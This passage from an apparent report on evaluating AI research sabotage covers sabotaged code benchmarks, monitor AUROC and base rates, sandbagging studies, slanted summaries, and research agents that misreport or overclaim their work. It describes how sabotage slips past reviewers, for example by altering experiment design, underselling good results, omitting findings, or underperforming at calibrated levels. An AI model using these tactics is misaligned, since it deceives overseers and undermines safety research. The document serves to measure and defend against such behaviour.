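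A team worried about targeted sabotage learns more from the success rate among the attempts a model chooses to make than from the average over all tasks. The team should also look for individual tasks on which the monitor fails every time. An average success rate of 5% could mean that sabotage succeeds 5% of the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in twenty and never on the rest. The second case is worse if the tasks where it always succeeds include the experiment that determines how the company trains its next model.

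Anthropic considered this moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks. It cautioned that its tests did not closely match the tasks of interest, that the model might have been sandbagging, and that the secret-keeping tests put the secret in the model's prompt, which may make it unrealistically hard to keep. In one of these tests, Anthropic gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, while another model questioned them. Opus 4.6 kept the password secret best, but no model did particularly well over long conversations.

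The last of the three reasons applies to any test that gives the model a harmful side task. In SHADE-Arena, the harmful instruction is in the model's context throughout, and the model may mention it simply because it is there. A model acting on a goal acquired in training would have no such text to repeat, so the tests may overestimate how often a real saboteur would reveal itself in its reasoning.

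### Auditing sabotaged research code

The monitors in SHADE-Arena read a record of the model's actions, but a research team often has only the finished code and the accompanying paper or report. Redwood Research tested whether reviewers can find sabotage in this material, using a benchmark called Auditing Sabotage Bench (ASMR-Bench). *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), an issue of a monthly digest of research papers, describes the design and results.

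Redwood took the code from nine existing AI safety projects, including work on monitoring chains of thought and on detecting sandbagging, and produced 11 sabotaged variants. Each variant makes a small change to the implementation that reverses a headline finding but leaves the method described in the paper the same. One project studied whether models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning. The original code gives an accuracy of 0.0%, while the sabotaged variant gives 12.9%, which suggests an ability that the original experiment did not find.

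Each auditor received one paper with its code, judged whether someone had sabotaged it, and proposed a fix. The best AI auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, could also run the experiments, and its first proposed fix was correct 42% of the time. Redwood recruited 31 people, who had two hours and help from an AI model, and their first fix was correct 38% of the time. There were only 11 variants, so each one accounts for about nine percentage points, and the four-point difference between the AI and the people is too small to mean much.

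The benchmark also measures how well auditors distinguish sabotaged code from honest code, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose an auditor gives each codebase a suspicion score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. An auditor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks sabotaged code above honest code has an AUROC of 1.

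For example, suppose an auditor gives two sabotaged codebases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. This makes six pairs of one sabotaged and one honest codebase. The sabotaged codebase scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 versus 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The curve in the name comes from varying the threshold at which the auditor raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the auditor catches more sabotage but also flags more honest work. The curve plots the share of sabotage caught against the share of honest work flagged at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability just described.

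Gemini 3.1 Pro had an AUROC of 0.77, and the people had 0.68. Both did better than guessing but were far from reliable. If the scores of honest and sabotaged code followed bell curves of equal width, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 could catch about 58% of sabotage while flagging 20% of honest work. If it had to limit false alarms to 1% of honest work, it would catch about 10% of sabotage.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* also reports that auditors usually caught sabotage that introduced formal errors in the code or mathematics, but rarely caught sabotage that changed the experiment's design, such as its settings, prompts or data. Most false alarms came from harmless oddities in honest code. A safety case that relies on code review should therefore test its reviewers on both kinds of sabotage, because a good score on ordinary bugs would be weak evidence that they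 can catch sabotaged design choices.

Some evidence suggests that models are worse saboteurs than people. When Opus 4.6 produced the sabotage, the auditors' first fix was correct 68% of the time. According to Redwood, the hardest part of effective sabotage is predicting which implementation detail will change the result, since most machine-learning experiments are surprisingly robust to small changes. Targeted tampering depends on this skill, so the difficulty supports an inability argument about that kind of sabotage. But good researchers need the same skill, so developers should expect it to improve as they make their assistants more useful.

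The 68% is too low to support the 2% limit suggested earlier for unnoticed reversals. The auditors' first fix was wrong in about a third of cases, although an auditor can notice that something is wrong without finding the right fix. The benchmark is also small, one person created the human-made sabotage, and the AI auditors had probably seen some of the published papers in training, which would inflate their scores. They would not have this advantage on unpublished work, which is most of what an internal assistant produces.

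### What a flag is worth when sabotage is rare

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common sabotage is, which the AUROC does not reflect. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant sabotages 1% of 10,000 pieces of research work, and that the reviewer flags 60% of the sabotaged work and 20% of the honest work. An AUROC of 0.77 would allow about that performance.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
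|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,040 | 7,960 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 2,040 flags, about 3%, are correct. If checking each flag takes one person two hours, finding those 60 takes 4,080 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Of the 7,960 unflagged pieces, 40 are still sabotaged, so review has reduced the rate of sabotage from 1% to 0.5%.

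The same reviewer would look much better in a benchmark of 11 sabotaged and nine honest codebases. It would flag on average 6.6 of the sabotaged ones and 1.8 of the honest ones, so nearly 80% of its flags would be correct. Reporting only how often flags are correct is therefore misleading unless sabotage is as common in the test as in real use.

The number of false alarms also affects the inability claim. A test usually counts a run as caught once the monitor flags it. In real use, a flag only protects the team if someone investigates it and reaches the right conclusion. Suppose the team can investigate only 200 of the 2,040 flags and picks them at random. It will look at about six of the 60 sabotaged pieces that the reviewer flagged. The reviewer's catch rate in the test would be 60%, but the team would catch at most about 6% of the sabotage.

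A team can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, though it then misses more sabotage, or by using several monitors. If three monitors with the same error rates made their mistakes independently, and the team investigated only what at least two of them flagged, it would catch about 65% of the sabotage and flag about 10% of the honest work. This would halve the false alarms, but about 94% of the flags would still be wrong. Real monitors would probably help less, because the same harmless oddities are likely to mislead all of them.

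The monitor that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview flagged about 2% of honest runs. At that rate, 9,900 honest pieces of work would produce 198 false alarms, which a team could plausibly investigate. This rate can't be compared directly with a false-alarm rate measured per step. In LinuxArena, another Redwood benchmark, Opus 4.6 completed sabotage undetected about 34% of the time when monitored by a small OpenAI model that wrongly flagged 1% of individual steps. If those errors were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

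### Inability relative to a reviewer

As the 2024 game suggests, whether a model can sabotage research unnoticed always depends on the reviewer. In a later experiment, Anthropic audited three models that sabotaged their work, and its automated auditor identified only one of them without help. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most concerning.

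A team that wants to use a published score should compare the review process in the test with its own, including the monitor's model and threshold, the records it can read, and the time people have to follow up its flags. If the team later turns the monitor off to save money, or its staff start skimming reports they used to read, the claim that the model cannot sabotage work unnoticed may become false even though the model has not changed.

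Test reviewers may also be more alert than colleagues in ordinary work. The people in Redwood's benchmark knew they were looking for sabotage. The two people who skim the code in the lying experiment mostly check that it runs and does roughly what they asked for. To measure how well they notice sabotage, testers would have to mix sabotaged work into what they normally review without telling them when, and remove it before anyone relied on it.

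Real teams, however, also replicate results as well as review them, and the tests described here largely leave replication out. It should work against the kind of sabotage in Redwood's benchmark because the paper still describes the honest method. Someone who wrote new code from that description should get the original finding and notice the discrepancy. A team that routinely replicates results is probably better protected than the auditors' scores suggest.

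How much replication helps depends on how the team does it. Running the assistant's code again will usually give the same wrong answer. Asking another copy of the assistant to write new code helps less than it seems to, because the second copy may have the same goals and make the same errors. If the method itself is flawed, such as when a set of questions favors one answer, a faithful replication will reproduce the flaw.

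The choice of which results to replicate also matters. Suppose an independent replication exposes 90% of reversed results. Replicating one result in ten at random would then expose 9% of them, while replicating every result that affects the training of the next model would expose 90% of the reversals that matter most. If a reviewer also independently caught 60% and the team followed up every flag, only 4% of those reversals would get through. If the assistant reversed the result in only half of its attempts, its overall success rate would be 2%, just within the suggested limit.

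This calculation assumes that the team knows which results matter. The team is likely to check a surprising success before acting on it, but less likely to check a disappointing result that leads it to drop a method. So if sabotage makes a good method look useless, the team might never replicate that result. A team that relies on replication to catch sabotage should also replicate some of its negative results.

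An inability claim can assume routine replication as an ordinary practice, provided that the reviewers in the tests also have the time and computing power to replicate results. The team can learn from a failed replication that a result is wrong, but not that someone sabotaged it, since honest results also fail to replicate. Knowing that the result is wrong is enough to stop the company from using a bad training method. But if the team attributes the discrepancy to an ordinary bug, it will keep using the assistant, which can then try to sabotage the next experiment.

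## Testing whether the model can do deliberately weak research

Replication exposes a tampered experiment because running the method honestly gives a different result, but it doesn't expose weak work in the same way. Suppose the assistant in the lying experiment tries the new training method with mediocre settings, records them accurately, and reports that the trained model lies as often as before. Anyone who repeats the experiment from the report will get the same result. The code contains no errors, but the assistant could have tried better settings.

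Honest research often fails, so a failure is weak evidence that the assistant is holding back. Suppose 70% of a team's ideas fail when the assistant does its best and 85% fail when it holds back. A supervisor who starts with a 1% suspicion that the assistant is holding back should raise it to about 1.2% after one failure, and only to about 7% after ten in a row. A planted fault could settle the question if someone found it and recognized it as deliberate.

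Weak research can be slow, as when the assistant takes a month to reach a correct answer it could have reached in a week. Testers can measure this by the time or computing power the model needs to reach a set quality. An assistant can also run every experiment competently but choose the wrong ones. Timing won't reveal this, so testers need experts who can judge, before seeing any results, which experiments were most worth running. Finally, the assistant may show these weaknesses only in safety research and do its best on everything else. The company would then have good reason to keep using the assistant while safety research fell behind.

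In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic thought that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for an experiment or safeguard. It later raised this estimated limit to fourfold for Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, it applied the fourfold limit only to projects that are at least one employee's main priority. None of these limits came from a test of sandbagging, and they allow for long delays, since at fourfold a safeguard that should take three months could take a year.

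### Anthropic's experiment-sandbagging study

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* describes a direct test of sandbagging in research work. Models wrote and ran code for 16 machine-learning tasks, with 5 to 20 runs per task. One task was to build a program that sorts book reviews into positive and negative. Each run had a time limit, and Anthropic scored the final submission on data the model had not seen or against a rubric.

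In some runs the model did the task normally. In others, Anthropic told it either to spoil the result subtly or to perform like a weaker model. A monitor then read the record of the run, without seeing the score, and rated how suspicious the run looked from 1 to 10. For the main results the monitor was Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from an earlier generation. Anthropic chose weaker monitors because a strong model that might sabotage research might also sabotage the monitoring.

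To sandbag effectively, a model had to lower its score without raising suspicion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), an updated model from October 2024, could not do this from instructions alone, and it looked much more suspicious as its score fell. It succeeded once Anthropic added a single example of effective sandbagging to the prompt. If the testers had stopped before adding the example, they would have wrongly concluded that the model could not sandbag effectively.

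Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), needed no example to underperform deliberately. Its performance fell about twice as far as its predecessor's, to the same level, and it drew less suspicion. With an example, it performed about as well as its predecessor did when trying to do well, and looked no more suspicious.

The monitors were poor at separating sandbagged runs from honest ones. They caught very few sandbagged runs at a false-alarm rate low enough for people to follow up the alarms, such as 5%, which was the measure Anthropic cared about most. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) as the monitor helped only slightly. But these monitors used a simple prompt, and Gasteiger, who ran the experiments, said in a talk, *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), that the team refined the saboteur's instructions much more than the monitor's. A carefully developed monitor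 might do better.

Two exclusions in the analysis matter to anyone who copies the design. Anthropic discarded runs in which the model failed to finish the task, so the results would miss a model that sandbagged by never finishing. When measuring detection, it also left out attempts that had not lowered performance. This is reasonable for rating a monitor, but an inability claim is about all attempts. If 40 of 100 attempts lower the score and the monitor catches 10 of those, the monitor has missed 75% of the effective attempts, and the model has succeeded unnoticed in 30% of all attempts. Testers should report both figures.

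Evaluators also have to say how large a drop counts as success. On the book-review task, a simple standard method is 84.5% accurate. Suppose the model reaches 93% when it tries and 88% when it holds back. That drop of five percentage points eliminates nearly 60% of the model's improvement over the simple method, which is a large loss if the research was meant to find such improvements.

Anthropic was not yet worried about these models because it believed that people would notice the sandbagging. This was the researchers' judgment. All the monitors in the study were AI models, so it did not measure how often people would notice. Gasteiger said more cautiously that people would recognize the sandbagging often enough, though not in every case.

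Gasteiger also thought that the models could not yet limit their weak work to research that is hard to check. This matters because developers can train sandbagging away wherever they have a reliable score. Even a weak monitor may help. When Anthropic mixed honest runs with sandbagged ones and had a monitor pick the best of five, the chosen run was honest about 1.5 to 3 times as often as a run picked at random. Training that rewarded the monitor's picks would push against sandbagging, even though the monitor couldn't reliably flag individual runs. But this result was for sandbagging without an example, and one of the scoring models Anthropic had used in its actual training did not favor honest runs.

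### Tests on later models

A model that can only fail badly is easy to notice, so it matters whether a model can control how weak its work is. Ward and colleagues found that agents could hold their performance on MLE-Bench's machine-learning tasks at targets the testers set below the agents' real ability. An agent with this skill could underperform while staying within the range its supervisors expect. The monitors in the same study were also worse at detecting sandbagging than at detecting sabotaged code, so a team can't assume that a monitor validated on planted faults will catch deliberately weak work.

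For the pilot report, Anthropic repeated its own test on Claude Opus 4, using a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Opus 4 lowered its performance about as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had and drew slightly less suspicion, though the difference was within the margin of error. When told to imitate a weaker model, it barely underperformed. Anthropic expected any deliberate sabotage to either be ineffective or look suspicious often enough for someone to detect it.

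This result offers limited reassurance. Anthropic had earlier presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that could sandbag effectively, so a similar result for Opus 4 does not show that Opus 4 is unable to sandbag. It also isn't clear why a generally more capable model was no better at sandbagging. Perhaps the skill doesn't grow with general ability, or perhaps the prompts failed to bring it out. Success depends on how the model balances damage against subtlety, which Anthropic found difficult to tune. However, light fine-tuning on similar tasks had produced no practically significant gains in slightly earlier models, which is some evidence against the prompts being the problem. Anthropic still gave the test little weight in its overall argument.

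The section on sabotage capability in Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 covers two other tests, SHADE-Arena and Subversion Strategy. Subversion Strategy measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks. Neither test measures whether a model can do deliberately weak research. Anthropic relied on evidence that the model was not inclined to sandbag. METR saw this as a significant issue because it thought the assessment behind that evidence was not sensitive enough to give strong assurance.

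For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lowered its rating of this evidence from strong to moderate. It also gave a moderate rating to human review and the other checks it uses to catch innocent errors. These checks can also catch deliberate errors, but an unpromising experiment may not contain any errors.

### What to compare the work with

In a capability test, testers can measure how much a model held back because they also run it on the same tasks with instructions to do its best. In ordinary use, supervisors don't have that second run and have to compare the work with something else. A test of whether they would notice sandbagging should give them the same comparison they will have in practice.

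Evaluators could compare the model's safety research with its work on similar tasks unrelated to safety. A gap between the two might reveal selective weakness, but this comparison would miss an assistant that holds back on everything. The main difficulty is finding similar tasks. Research areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure that, in February 2026, Anthropic was not confident it could detect sandbagging by looking for unusually bad performance in particular areas. It did observe that scores on safety-relevant test tasks improved from model to model much as scores on general capability tasks did. A model that began to hold back on safety tasks would fall behind this trend. But the trend would look normal if every model in the series had held back to a similar degree, or if the sandbagging happened only in work that nobody scores.

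An earlier model is a convenient comparison because the team already has its results on similar work. A new assistant that does worse than its predecessor is a sign that something is wrong, but if it does equally well, the team may conclude that progress in that area has been slow. Anthropic was particularly concerned about a model that matches its predecessor on hard-to-check safety work and performs at full strength elsewhere. Such a model would look no worse than the ones its users were used to. Anthropic thought this would be difficult to do perfectly, since the model would have to be consistent across related tasks and correctly judge which tasks were hard to check.

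Human experts can show that a better result was possible, even if no model has achieved one. They are also the best available judges of whether the assistant chose sensible experiments. But because models and people have different strengths, an assistant may do its best and still fall short of an expert, or match the expert while holding back, especially on tasks where models already outperform people. Experts are also expensive, and because they disagree with each other, a team would need several for each project to know how much of a gap is ordinary variation.

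The last option is to train the model further on the task, rewarding good results, and compare its work before and after. If performance jumps after very little training, the model may have had the ability all along. A large gain after long training is ambiguous, because the model may have learned something new. The method requires a reliable score to train on, which is often missing in the research where sandbagging is most worrying. Anthropic argues that its ordinary training on checkable coding and machine-learning tasks already discourages sandbagging on such tasks, and that the effect probably carries over somewhat to experimental safety research. It rated this protection as weak and noted that it did not train directly for performance on safety-specific tasks. Further training can also reveal whether a model is underperforming in a capability test.

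### A matched comparison with numbers

Suppose a team gives its assistant 60 safety research tasks and 60 other tasks, which experts have matched for length and apparent difficulty. The assistant succeeds at 27 of the safety tasks (45%) and 36 of the others (60%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

The standard error of this gap is √(0.45 × 0.55/60 + 0.60 × 0.40/60), or about nine points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from −3 to 33 points, so the result is compatible with either no gap or a very large one. If the true gap were 15 points, the team would need about 170 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at this level of confidence.

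Running more tasks would still not show that the gap was sandbagging, because the safety tasks may be harder than they looked. The team can check this by running an earlier model on the same tasks. The team may also find that the assistant openly refused some of them. Models sometimes refuse to help with safety research, and Kirk, Souly and colleagues test for this as well as sabotage in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Suppose the assistant refused six of the safety tasks and the team counted these as failures.

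| Comparison | Safety tasks | Other tasks | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, all tasks | 45% | 60% | 15 | −3 to 33 |
| Assistant, without refused tasks | 50% | 60% | 10 | −8 to 28 |
| Earlier model, all tasks | 30% | 40% | 10 | −7 to 27 |

Without the refused tasks, the assistant's gap is the same as the earlier model's, and the apparent sandbagging disappears. But the difference between the two gaps is uncertain by about 25 points in either direction, so the assistant could still be holding back a great deal. The team would need about 330 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap 15 points larger than the earlier model's, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

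Leaving out refusals can introduce its own error. If the assistant would have succeeded at all six tasks it refused, its score on the safety tasks would be 55%, and if it would have failed them all, 45%. The gap not explained by refusals is therefore between five and 15 points. Refusals can also be partial. An assistant trained to avoid harm may work halfheartedly on safety research that involves building models that lie or writing requests designed to make a model misbehave. This lowers its scores just as sandbagging would. Testers can look for it by including tasks that have nothing to do with safety but look equally unpleasant.

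The earlier model is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since it may have held back on the same tasks. The comparison can also depend on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. Over all tasks, the assistant's gap is 15 points and the earlier model's is 10, but the ratios are identical because each model does three quarters as well on safety tasks as on the others. The team should choose the scale before seeing the results.

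Repeating each task takes less work than writing new ones but adds less information than it seems to. If half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, ten runs on each of 60 tasks provide only about as much information as 109 independent runs, and more repeats could not raise that number above 120.

A larger loss is much easier to detect. If the assistant's success rate on safety tasks fell from 60% to 30%, and the two sets were equally difficult, about 40 tasks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This supports Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview that sandbagging frequent and severe enough to do significant harm would very probably be noticeable, because researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

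The argument assumes that harm grows with the amount of weak work. Suppose instead that the assistant does its best on 55 of the 60 safety tasks and deliberately fails the other five, so that its success rate falls from 60% to 55%. Detecting that gap would take about 1,500 tasks of each kind. The harm could still be serious if the five include the experiments that a new safeguard depends on. For those experiments, a team would learn more by asking an expert to attempt the same research independently than by collecting more scores.

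## Testing whether the model can mislead researchers with summaries and advice

After an assistant runs a sound experiment, people act on what it tells them about the results. In the lying experiment, two people skim the code but everyone reads the half-page report. If the report misleads them, the company can choose the wrong training method even though every number in the logs is correct.

Suppose the assistant asks each copy of the small model 400 questions, 300 about general facts and 100 about the model's own actions. The table shows how often each copy lies.

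| Questions | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (300) | 90 (30%) | 45 (15%) |
| The model's own actions (100) | 10 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| All (400) | 100 (25%) | 70 (17.5%) |

The method halves lies about general facts but makes lies about the model's own actions two and a half times as common. A safety team would probably reject it, because the team needs models to be honest about what they have done.

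The assistant could still get the team to adopt the method. It could make a false statement, such as that lying fell on both kinds of question. It could omit the negative finding and report only that lying fell from 25% to 17.5%, which is true. It could play down the increase by mentioning it in the last sentence as "some variation between question types". Or it could print the whole table but slant the recommendation, advising the team to adopt the method now and look into the increase later.

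Someone who checks each sentence against the results will catch only the false statement. They would notice the omission only if they asked for a breakdown that the report never mentions. Distorted emphasis and slanted recommendations are hard to call errors, because honest researchers also disagree about which findings matter most. Replication doesn't help much, since another team would get the same table. Testers should therefore measure what readers decide, as well as whether they spot false statements.

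### The rigged-summary test

Balesni and colleagues outline a test of this ability in which a person has five minutes with a research paper to judge whether a model's summary of it is honest or deliberately misrepresents the findings. They reported no results from the test.

Researchers have to compare how often reviewers accept rigged summaries with how often they accept honest ones. If reviewers accept 88 of 100 honest summaries and 80 of 100 rigged ones, the difference is eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 18. Because the interval includes zero, the trial cannot show that reviewers tell the two kinds apart.

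The trial also doesn't show that reviewers lack skill. The testers would need about 325 summaries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. They would need more if a few reviewers judged many summaries each, because one credulous reviewer would then affect many results.

A larger trial would still not support the developer's claim that the model can't mislead researchers, though. Reviewers accepted 80% of the rigged summaries, with an interval from about 71% to 87%, so even at the low end most get through. Although the trial is too small to show whether reviewers have slight skill at spotting rigged summaries or none, it rules out the level of skill that the claim requires.

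The test also doesn't measure whether readers make the right decision. A reviewer can correctly judge every sentence of a summary to be accurate and still decide wrongly because of what the summary leaves out. Testers can measure this effect by taking a past project for which they know the right decision, giving some readers an honest report and others a slanted one, and asking each reader to decide. If 15 of 100 readers choose wrongly after the honest report and 40 of 100 after the slanted one, the difference is 25 points, with an interval from about 13 to 37. This result would refute a claim that slanted reports raise the rate of wrong decisions by at most 10 points, even if readers had rated both reports as equally accurate.

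Testers should also report results separately for each way of misleading researchers. Five minutes with a paper may be enough to find a false number but not to notice a missing experiment, and an average over both would hide that difference.

### Anthropic's tests with people and with AI judges

Anthropic's 2024 sabotage evaluations tested whether an AI model could steer people to wrong decisions. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without the model's help. Anthropic told some versions of the model to steer participants to the wrong decision, some more aggressively than others, while a control version did not try to influence them. Participants also rated how suspicious they found the model's behavior.

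People who worked with the most aggressive version were less likely to decide correctly, but they were more suspicious of it. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Anthropic's summary gives the direction of these effects but no figures. It describes the experiment as small, so a moderate effect from the subtler versions could easily have gone undetected.

Many participants noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept the advice without skepticism. Anthropic therefore could not say whether the model had manipulated people skillfully or whether they had been apathetic or too trusting. This distinction is less important for a claim that the model can't mislead researchers, because a team that trusts its assistant too much will make the wrong decision whether or not the model is skillful. The developer needs to know whether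 its own researchers check the model's work, as some participants did.

A later experiment is closer to research but had no human participants. In what it calls a preliminary part of its 2025 sandbagging study, Anthropic used solutions with known benchmark scores from 15 machine-learning tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) wrote three justifications for each solution: an ordinary one that argued for it as strongly as possible, an exaggerated one, and a deliberately weak one. A judge model, which could not run the code, then read two solutions with their justifications and predicted which would score higher. The goal of the sabotage was to make the judge pick the worse solution.

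Underselling the better solution was very effective at misleading the judges, while overselling the worse one made little difference. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet even preferred ordinary justifications to exaggerated ones. Weaker judges were easier to mislead, and the judges were only moderately accurate even without manipulation. Models weaker than the saboteur could barely detect the deliberately weak justifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at this, but it rated almost all justifications as exaggerated or sandbagged, so its ratings would have been of limited use.

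In this setup, the judges' best defense would have been to ignore the justifications. But Anthropic points out that decisions would then be only as good as the weaker judge could make alone. A research team faces the same choice, because it asks for advice when it can't easily work out the answer itself.

We don't know how well people would resist the same tactic. Like the judges, they might do worse against underselling than overselling, because a lukewarm account of a good method can look like honest caution. A test on people should therefore include both reports that undersell a good method and reports that oversell a bad one.

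### How accurately research agents report their work

Agents often misreport their work even when nobody has told them to mislead. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its records. The agents' instructions required every number to be traceable to the logs.

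An AI model applied the check, and one failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and different software, and twice as many passed, so the exact failure rate depends heavily on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper, for example, reported the result of an unmodified baseline as the result of the proposed method. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind.

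Omissions can be as misleading as wrong numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted omissions separately from false statements. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked the transcripts for which files each model had read from. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model read nothing from at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about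 1.8 times as often as models that had read from every file.

Counting both false claims and omissions, xAI's Grok 4.6 misled its reader in 76% of incomplete runs and Claude Opus 5 in 59%. Counting only false claims would make Grok 4.6 seem far more honest, because it made one in about 10% of its incomplete runs, against 59% for Opus 5. Grok 4.6 left the gap unmentioned in another 66%, which Opus 5 never did.

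Other papers describe similar behavior. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to report experiments faithfully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also offers some evidence of careful reporting. In its two case studies, the agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. Subagents, which did parts of the work for the main agent, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

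These studies show that a team can't treat an agent's report as a reliable record of what the agent did. They do not show that a model could mislead a team on purpose, and Smyth and colleagues infer nothing about intent. Frequent unintentional errors make sabotage harder to recognize, because a team that finds a number from the wrong run in a report will usually be right to call it a mistake.

### What persuasion studies say about expert readers

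Models can be highly persuasive when told to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, AI models shifted people's agreement with a policy position 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

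The experts in these experiments did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants, so the results don't show that AI can mislead experts about their own field. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 points), but these figures don't measure how far AI moved each group. Even a well-informed survey participant is also very different from a researcher reading about their own experiment.

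Researchers have protections that the participants lacked. They can look at the results themselves, ask a colleague, and take a day to think, and experiments can more often settle their questions. But a researcher who has relied on the same assistant for months and found it nearly always right may trust it more than the participants trusted a stranger they talked to for about 15 minutes, which could make the researcher easier to mislead.

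The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that it had lied or made things up. This should worry expert readers too. They would presumably be better at spotting false claims about subjects they know, but they use an assistant partly to learn things they don't know.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect a research team that starts training its next model a week after reading a misleading report.

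The experiments also suggest that capping the length of reports might weaken slanted advice. AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it delivered. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But a short report has to leave more out, so a cap makes omissions easier to excuse unless the research team specifies beforehand which results the report must contain.

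### Testing people or arguing from missing skills

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer to argue instead that the model lacks a skill it would need to mislead the team. This argument works only if every way of misleading the team requires that skill. Inventing data that agree with the logs may well be difficult, but leaving a row out of a table is easy. To slant a report, the model mainly needs to recognize which findings matter and write clearly, which any useful assistant can do.

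Weakness at one kind of sabotage is also poor evidence of weakness at another. In an Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), given only instructions, could not effectively sandbag machine-learning experiments but did write justifications that misled AI judges. A developer who had tested only whether it could sandbag experiments might have concluded that it could not sabotage research at all.

The indirect argument is more plausible when a model would have to mislead researchers over a long period. A model that slants its advice for months has to keep its account consistent through many questions from different people, and in Anthropic's password test no model was particularly good at keeping a secret over long conversations. But the difficulty of staying consistent would not protect a team that bases a decision on a single report.

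Participants in direct tests, as in tests of code review, will be more alert than colleagues doing ordinary work. A result from 100 strangers may not apply to the five people who decide how to train the next model, and most areas of safety research have too few specialists for a large trial. If its researchers agree beforehand, the developer can partly get around these problems by mixing slanted reports on old projects into their normal reading, as it can with sabotaged code.

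Balesni and colleagues suggest that trusted models could replace human evaluators in most runs of their test. This would make large trials affordable, but different things may mislead models than mislead people. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, audits have found that automated reviewers inflate ratings of papers written by language models and penalize statements that are critical or flag risks. Such a reviewer could prefer the report that omits bad news. Testers should have people and models judge the same sample of reports, and rely on models alone only for the kinds of misreporting on which the two groups perform similarly.

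### Raw logs, rerun analyses and independent summaries

A team can protect itself by checking the evidence behind a report, such as raw logs, and an inability claim may assume these checks if they are ordinary practice. Merely searching the logs for a reported number is nearly useless against misattribution, because a misattributed number usually does appear in the logs. In the data that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support.

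They therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the labels around a number in the files match the words around it in the paper. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about 23% of all the results, and most of the rest also had proper support. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the number, not evidence that it is false.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognized nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The program and the model worked best together. Excluding results used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were correct. However, both methods start from the numbers in the report, so neither can find a result that the assistant left out.

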